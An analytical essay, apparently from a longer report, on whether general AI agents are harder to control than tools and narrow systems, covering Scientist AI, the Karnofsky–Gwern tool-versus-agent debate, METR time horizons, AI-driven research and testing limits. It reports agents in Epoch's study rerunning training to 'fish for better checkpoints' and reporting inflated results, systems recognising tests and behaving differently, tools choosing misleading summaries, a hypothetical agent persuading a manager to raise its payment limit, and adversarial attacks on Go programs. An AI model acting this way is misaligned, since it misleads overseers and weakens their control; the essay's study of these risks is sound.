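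The theory is further along than the engineering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a more formal argument that the training target rewards accuracy and honesty. The method rewrites each claim in the data as a statement that its source made the claim, which is true even if the claim is false. It then adds the underlying facts as unobserved variables, so that training favours explaining the data over imitating it. The data fully determine the correct probability of each unobserved fact, and according to the paper, the system's answers approach that probability as training improves.

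*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows why a reward for true answers may not be enough. The paper calls an answer honest if it reports what the system considers most likely. A capable, well-informed system that is honest will also be truthful, but one trained to give true answers may still be dishonest in new situations. For example, it might learn to say whatever its developers would believe, which would differ from an honest answer only on questions they can't check.

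Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem than a chatbot, because its training target is a probability rather than a person's approval. But this target only helps if the network gets close to it, and developers can't measure how close it is on questions nobody can answer. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The system could miss an important explanation without any sign that it had. Bengio and colleagues would give it all existing scientific theories to start with, but these would help least where the system went beyond human knowledge.

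### How a predictor becomes an agent

Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for an agent's next step toward some goal, carries out that step, and adds the results to the next query. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people might do this deliberately or by accident, and that it could lead to a loss of control. Like Shah, they accept that even a single plan could contain dangerous intermediate goals. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that competition would push people toward agents, because agents outcompete tools.

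A second copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer for harm, but a thief or a reckless owner could remove this safeguard. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that technical measures have to be combined with security, laws and treaties.

This objection means that a safe design could make a dangerous one easier to build, not that the predictor itself would seek power. Whoever obtained the predictor would already have most of what a superhuman agent needs. In Aguirre's terms, an oracle is strong in generality and intelligence and lacks only autonomy. A licence for such a system would have to cover who can access it and how they use it, as well as how its developers trained it.

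### From designs to research priorities

The first *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference whose participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It reproduced Aguirre's diagram of the three properties as overlapping circles and proposed a line of research on limiting each. The second edition, published in July 2026, kept the diagram but changed the proposed research.

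| Property to limit | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Train systems that have as little agency as possible | Put agents in "sandboxes" that restrict what they can affect |
| Generality | Remove risky knowledge, or train systems for one domain | Suppress particular dangerous abilities with "machine unlearning" |
| Intelligence | Limit how capable a system is within a domain | Match a system's ability to the difficulty and danger of its task |

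The biggest change between the 2025 and 2026 editions is a shift in aim from building non-agentic systems to containing agents. Companies had released many more agents in the meantime, and the contributors added a separate report on managing them. They also gave more attention to preparing society for failures, because attempts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. Both editions suggest using non-agentic AI, such as Scientist AI, to check agents.

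Limits on generality have proved hard to make permanent. According to the 2026 edition, even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. In one experiment, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data worked more than ten times as well as methods applied after training. But a system that lacks only this knowledge is still general. These techniques protect more against criminal misuse than against a capable agent escaping control.

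The two editions show broad agreement that limiting these properties deserves research. They don't show agreement that governments should bar systems that combine all three, because the contributors left out policy proposals. The diagram's appearance also isn't an independent endorsement of Aguirre's approach, because both editions were planned with help from Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others.

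### A prohibition, and rivals who might refuse it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as well as people as far apart politically as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

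The demand is narrower than Aguirre's, which would also bar full AGI that matched the best people without far surpassing them. The prohibition could be lifted once scientists and the public agreed, but the statement doesn't include details on who would judge that agreement or how governments would enforce the prohibition. Experts currently disagree so much about loss of control that the scientific condition is far from met.

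A government might refuse to join a global agreement because it feared falling behind. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope safer AI would make agreement easier because each side would give up less.

Suppose two rival countries would each gain 10 units of benefit by building unrestricted agents instead of safer tools. Each country's agents would also create a risk, with an expected harm of 6 units to itself and 6 to its rival. Each country has a reason to build agents, because its gain of 10 is more than the 6 units of harm it would cause itself. But if both build them, each suffers 12 units of expected harm and ends up worse off. If better tools reduced the advantage of agents from 10 units to 4, neither country would have a reason to build them,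 even without a treaty.

This works only if the countries believe in the risk. A government that put its own expected loss at 2 would still build agents for a gain of 4. Bengio and colleagues note that some people consider the risks insignificant and a few would welcome the replacement of humanity by more intelligent machines. Aguirre tells national security officials that a race between the United States and China would only determine which nation "superintelligence gets first", but this won't persuade a government that expects to keep its own system under control. Such a government would need to see evidence that control is likely to fail, or face a treaty whose other members could detect a secret project and make continuing worse for it than stopping.

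## Whether development is moving toward general agents

Aguirre and Bengio would need less help from governments if developers already preferred tools to agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should expect tools, and criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. Gwern Branwen later argued that even people who wanted tools would end up building agents. There is now enough evidence to check both predictions.

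### Karnofsky's route planner

A LessWrong user reposted the relevant part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to take a particular route.

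In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then describes that action to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose which kind of program to build. Nearly all software at the time was a tool or could easily become one. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

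He considered the objection that a tool would have to act to collect the data it needs. He replied that a tool could recommend collecting more data, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

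Yudkowsky replied a month later. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he argued that tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and that few leading thinkers on AGI had proposed it. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, he had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including what knowledge to acquire.

One difficulty, which Armstrong (2012) explained in *Tools versus agents*, is that people may be unable to check a tool's plan themselves. A driver can judge a route from a map, but a plan to cure a disease might consist of thousands of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and running a long series of computer commands. People would have to rely on the tool's summary. If the tool chose the summary people were most likely to approve, it might choose a misleading one.

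Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested that a tool could rank plans by what would happen if people carried them out, rather than by what would happen after people read the list. This removes the incentive to persuade, but it is only a partial answer because somebody still has to define what counts as an accurate summary of a plan that nobody fully understands. Google Maps doesn't have this problem because drivers already know what they want from a route.

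### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two separate arguments. The economic one is that an agent is worth more because it doesn't have to wait for a person. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's review takes up a share h of the total time, then however fast the AI becomes:

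maximum speed-up = 1 / h

If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, faster AI can at most double its speed, because the wait stays the same. The speed gained by removing the person therefore grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 30 minutes to prepare a document and a person takes another 30 minutes to check it. Removing the check would make the process twice as fast. If the AI needed only one minute to prepare the document, removing the check would make the process 31 times as fast.

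| | Time with a check | Time without a check | Gain from removing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| AI that works ten times as fast | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times as fast |

People may also stop adding much to the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People then mostly limited themselves to preparing openings.

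He adds that customers generally want results rather than advice. They would rather get somewhere without driving than have Google Maps tell them how to drive there. Waymo now sells driverless rides, but its taxis are narrow agents, so the economic argument favours autonomy more clearly than generality.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. The case for adopting agents is weakest where human checking is quick compared with the rest of the work, or where a mistake does much more harm than a delay. A drug company might save a day by letting an AI approve a clinical trial, but the trial would still take years.

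### Gwern's argument about learning

The other argument, from Gwern, is that agents will be more intelligent than tools because a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. This argument would apply even if nobody were in a hurry.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a reaction works. A system that chooses its own experiments can test the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat. It finds the answer in ten tests, because 2^10 = 1,024. A system given the results of ten tests at randomly chosen settings will still have about 170 candidates left, on average.

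Gwern finds such choices at every level of AI. The last column below separates those that affect the outside world from those that don't.

| What the system chooses | Example | Acts on the outside world? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of its input to concentrate on | A translation program returns to an ambiguous word | No |
| How much computation to use | A model works longer on a hard question | No |
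| Which examples to learn from | An image classifier picks the photographs it is least sure about | No |
| How to design a network | A program tries out thousands of layouts | Only on its developers' computers |
| Which experiments to run | A laboratory system selects the next chemical to test | Yes |

He also offers a short proof that the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always imitate a tool by answering and taking no other action.

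This argument shows that choice is useful, but its concept of agency is much broader than Karnofsky's. A translation program that decides which word to look at again is still a tool, because a person decides what to do with the translation. Developers can get most of the benefits in the table without letting a system send an email or spend money. The proof also covers only the best possible performance, not what an agent costs to train or how much damage it does while learning. The last row is the difficult case, because a system that has to learn about the world by experimenting on it needs either some autonomy or a person to run each experiment, which brings back the delay in the economic argument.

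### Are companies building general agents?

For about a decade, Karnofsky's prediction looked good. The chatbots of 2022 and early 2023 were general systems that produced text for people to read. One commenter on the April 2023 LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing them. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

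They have since made much progress. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. The table combines the figures in *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, with the level Faisal reported for METR's November update.

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
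| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | About 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer:

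P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

When the task length t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of 3 hours or less. An employer who needs reliable work would therefore find the agent much less impressive than the 12-hour figure suggests.

The professionals METR uses to time its tasks lack a regular employee's background knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour" task may take that employee much less time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of task that AI can complete differs greatly between fields.

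The exact figures are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in a March note on its modelling assumptions that the choice of tasks alone could often make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, which raises the 50% figure and lowers the 80% one. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would cut 12 hours to about 8. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans would need for them are estimates, so "about a working week" is rough.

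METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long raises all the horizons without changing how fast they grow. The trend would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

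But equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore probably easier to achieve than the ninefold increase from o1 to GPT-5.2.

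The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task horizons estimated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. From his numbers, the companies' horizons work out to only about 12 and 9 minutes.

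METR uses people who are new to each project, which probably explains part of this gap. Impossible tasks could explain some of it too. If 15% of the requests inside a company can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted, and these two factors don't explain that as easily. Office work often lacks the clear specifications that METR's original tasks all had.

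Companies are therefore building general agents, although the agents are much better at well-specified software tasks than at most jobs. This is closer to Gwern's prediction than to Karnofsky's. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculation from action, since the same model can run a chatbot or a coding agent. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, and companies had commercial reasons to do that. They have mostly followed the route Karnofsky suggested for data collection, in which people stop doing particular reviews once a system seems reliable.

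The evidence for Gwern's learning argument is more mixed. Models get much of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people wrote, which requires no actions in the world. Newsroom America attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, as Gwern would expect. But reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

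### How much AI research does AI do?

The leading companies want agents that can do AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. The companies may not succeed, but this goal makes them less likely to settle for tools.

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

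Writing 90% of the code doesn't amount to doing 90% of the research, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. Under Amdahl's law, the time these other tasks take limits the overall speedup. If coding used to take 40% of a project's time and now takes none, the project finishes only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

Two METR studies tried to measure the speed-up more directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot with a single, clearly scored task, but the random assignment makes it unlikely that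 the people given Fable 5 were already faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the whole company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

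Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but didn't work on its assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her view is reasonable given METR's central estimate, but the lower part of METR's range is well below the threshold.

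The pace of progress then depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If AI doubles the pace once and provides no further speedup, a year brings two years' worth of progress. But suppose each year's worth of progress makes AI good enough to double the pace again. The first year's worth takes 6 months, the next 3 months, the next 6 weeks, and the total never exceeds 12 months, however many steps follow. This kind of calculation is why Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It assumes that every part of research can be automated.

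### Epoch's attempt to have AI invent something

Epoch AI tested that assumption by having AI agents try to match a recent human discovery without having seen it (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Epoch gave 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no internet access. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, running experiments and analysing the results until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch used the original paper's improvement as the standard.

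Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seemed to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Their write-ups gave a different impression because both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. Both models recognized in their working notes that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such agents would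 need people to check everything they reported.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, and neither model matched the paper's results. This suggests that the models have trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with the right one.

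*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in the two case studies where Kapoor and Narayanan saw reviewers reject AI-written research. The agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors weren't satisfied with the results.

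One discovery and two case studies are a small sample, and companies have since released better models. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far higher than those of a year earlier. But the results are consistent with METR's estimate of a doubled pace. AI can greatly speed up research in which people choose the direction and check the conclusions, well before it can sustain that research alone. The estimates of compounding growth depend on AI sustaining research alone, or at least doing enough of it that human judgment no longer limits the pace.

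### Are general agents replacing narrow systems?

Narrow systems have continued to improve despite the rise of general agents. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the center did.

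Narrow AI has also done well in medicine. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, found that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. AI support did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

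Both systems fit Karnofsky's description, since a forecaster decides what warning to issue and a radiologist decides whether to call a patient back. They also know exactly what they want from the AI and can later find out whether it was right, so they can trust its output more easily than a summary of a thousand-step plan.

Both results compared narrow systems with human experts and older forecasting models, so neither shows that a narrow system beats a general one. Mathematics offers a more direct comparison. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of the company's general Gemini model solved five of that year's six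 problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems were different, but the general model needed much less help and time.

General models have a clear advantage in mathematics because it consists of reasoning in language and symbols, which they already do for many other purposes. A hurricane model learns from measurements of the atmosphere, and general skills such as writing contracts wouldn't obviously improve its forecasts. Narrow systems will probably last longest in fields like hurricane forecasting, which have plenty of specialised data and a well-defined output.

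The continued use of narrow systems is only weak evidence against uncontrollable general intelligence. Hospitals could use narrow AI to read scans for decades while software companies ran general agents, and under the first section's classification this would still be a future with general agents. Narrow systems would affect the forecast more if they reduced demand for general agents, but there is little sign of that in the companies' plans so far.

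### One agent or many services?

Products called agents usually have several parts. To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Commercial products may add separate models for planning, searching and checking. This looks somewhat like Drexler's collection of AI services, so someone could argue that companies are in fact building services.

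The same programs can be separate tools or parts of an agent, depending on whether a person or another program controls how they are used. Suppose a shipping company uses DeepMind's model to predict a hurricane, a second program to calculate safe routes and a third to send orders to its ships. If a dispatcher reads the forecast, compares the routes and decides which orders to send, the company has three tools. If a language model does the dispatcher's job with the goal of delivering the cargo on time, the whole system is an agent, even though the forecasting model hasn't changed.

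The key factor is therefore whether a person makes the decisions that connect the parts. In intermediate cases, the dispatcher might approve only the routes that cost more than $50,000, or might approve all of them without looking. The company can move the same set of programs from one end of this range to the other by changing its procedures, without any improvement in the AI.

As Drexler argued, separate parts can still make a system easier to supervise. The shipping company could record every message between the programs, or switch off the one that sends orders while keeping the forecasts. But this helps only if somebody reads the messages and the language model can't send orders by another route. Gwern's economic argument applies to that person too, because the ships wait while they read.

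## Whether generality makes systems harder to control

A language model that routes a shipping company's fleet is probably harder to control than a program that forecasts hurricanes. But the language model knows about more subjects, acts without a dispatcher's approval, and can reason its way around more obstacles, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. If autonomy causes most of the difficulty, people can reduce it by building general systems that don't act alone, which is the idea behind Scientist AI. If generality causes most of it, even a general system that only answers questions needs more caution than an equally skilled narrow one.

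A general system could be harder to control for four reasons. It encounters more situations than its developers can test, it may recognise a test and behave differently, its goals are harder to specify, and it can act in more ways.

### More situations than anyone can test

Suppose developers run n independent tests and see no failures. If the system's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives what statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

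(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, so it could still fail up to 300 times in a million uses. At any higher failure rate, 10,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. The table shows what happens to the bound when they aren't.

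| Case, after 10,000 clean tests | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|
| Use matches the tests | 300 |
| The system recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those | 3,000 |
| 1% of use resembles nothing in the tests | About 10,300 |
| The tests cover 1,000 kinds of task, ten tests each, and one user needs only one kind | About 260,000 |

Developers of a narrow system can often stay close to the top row. A breast-screening program gets the same kind of image every time, and its developers can collect scans from the hospitals that will use it. They still have to watch for changes such as a new type of scanner. Nobody can collect a similar sample for a general assistant, because users will make requests that nobody has anticipated. In the third row, the tests put no limit on failures in the unfamiliar 1%, which accounts for 10,000 of the 10,300.

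In the last row, an assistant could pass every test and still get a quarter of its drug doses wrong. Its developers would need 10 million tests to bring the bound down to 0.03% for every kind of task. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because a general model uses many of the same skills for different tasks, so success at one is some evidence about another. But generality alone causes the problem, even if the assistant isn't especially clever and doesn't act on its own.

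Each test takes longer when a system is more autonomous. Software can check 10,000 short answers quickly, but 10,000 runs of an agent that works for a week add up to about 190 years of running time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The undecidability theorems rule out a universal safety check, which would have made sampling unnecessary.

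### Recognising a test

In the table's second row, only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests show how the system behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognised all of them, no number of clean results would show this.

Recognising a test takes both capability and generality. A breast-screening program treats a test scan like any other, because nothing in its training concerns tests or what happens after them. A language model has learned from text about AI evaluations, so it may notice that a customer's details look invented and infer that it is being tested. It needs no autonomy to do this, so the problem also affects systems that only answer questions. But recognising a test does harm only if the system also has a goal or a learned habit that makes it behave differently.

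Developers can make their tests more realistic. Chen and colleagues propose software that would take a few examples of a newly discovered failure and generate realistic tests for it. In some of their experiments, they rejected any training method that made a model more likely to recognise an evaluation.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

If a narrow task were enough to make testing reliable, Go programs should be among the easiest AI systems to trust, because the rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded the opponent only for winning, so it could learn to exploit KataGo's mistakes without learning to play well.

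The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers patched KataGo to prevent this, and the patched version won all 1,000 games against the same opponent. By the rule above, its failure rate against that opponent was below about 0.3%. The researchers then trained a new opponent, which won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. The patched version's record against the first opponent was therefore almost worthless for predicting how it would do against the second.

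The new opponent got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet human amateurs could beat the new opponent. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

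Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- **Studying the trap.** KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but further training raised that attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's training.
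- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on another design, and it fell for the ring too.

Beginners can easily learn to avoid this trap, but the programs' great skill in ordinary games didn't protect them from it. Greater capability alone may not make other systems reliable either.

KataGo's narrowness limited the damage from its failures, though it didn't prevent them. KataGo can only place stones or pass, so the worst it can do is lose. How much damage a narrow system can do depends on its domain. A driverless taxi is also narrow, but its worst mistakes can kill people. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because an attacker has few legal moves, which should make defence easier. It is reasonable to expect a language model that accepts any text to be harder to defend, but neither study compared a narrow system with a general one of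 equal skill.

### Harder goals and more ways to act

A Go program's aim is to win, which the rules define, while a general assistant has to balance many aims, and the right balance changes with the situation. It should refuse to help someone with a chemical weapon, but refusing to answer a history question is useless. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) give the example of an adult who lets a young child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. Developers of a chess program can ignore such considerations, but developers of a household assistant have to account for them and can't list them all in advance.

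Generality creates most of this difficulty, and autonomy makes it more dangerous by removing the person who might notice a misunderstanding in time. A more capable model is more likely to understand what people mean, but it is also better at finding unintended ways to satisfy the letter of an instruction.

The number of ways a system can act depends mainly on its autonomy and permissions. A Go player has at most 362 options: the 361 points on the board and a pass. An agent that can type a 20-character computer command has about 10^39 options. Most of those commands would do nothing, so the number doesn't measure danger, but there are too many to review one by one, and a list of forbidden commands will probably miss some harmful ones. Least privilege avoids this problem by limiting what the agent's account can change.

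Generality matters again once an agent has some permissions, because an agent with broad knowledge can find uses for them that nobody foresaw. The invoice-paying agent, for example, might use an email account to persuade a manager to raise its payment limit. A narrow payment program with the same account couldn't do that. Testing such abilities can also be risky, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed.

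### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Broad knowledge might also make a system safer, if it led the system to reconsider a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon use this possibility to criticise what they consider the standard argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. They set it out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
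2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" don't show that rivers hold money.

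Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, AlphaGo already has a superhuman level of it and threatens nobody. It can't consider anything outside its "frame", the range of things it takes into account, which is limited to the board. If both premises are about general intelligence, a system that can consider things beyond the board should also be able to ask whether winning is worth the consequences.

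Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. In the standard argument, this system could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why it would be capable of one thought but not the other.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, it might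 switch in order to save them.

On this account, the improved AlphaGo can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. It could understand that killing people causes suffering and still not care, because suffering has no effect on how often it wins at Go.

Häggström admits that his reply could fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. A sufficiently intelligent AI would then abandon a goal such as making paperclips. He doubts that all three claims are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without eliminating it.

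Häggström successfully answers the charge that the argument is invalid. One definition of intelligence that Müller and Cannon quote is the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't require an agent to judge its goals, so an agent could have that ability to a superhuman degree, understand the whole world, and use its understanding only to serve the goal it started with.

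Müller and Cannon's point about frames still holds, however. A system that plans only within a board game, as Stockfish does, has no reason to interfere with people or off-switches. This is good grounds for considering narrow systems safer.

The orthogonality thesis is also only the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises how people move from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. Neither the thesis nor the size of the design space can establish which goals training will produce. A model also may not have a single fixed goal like the paperclip maker's.

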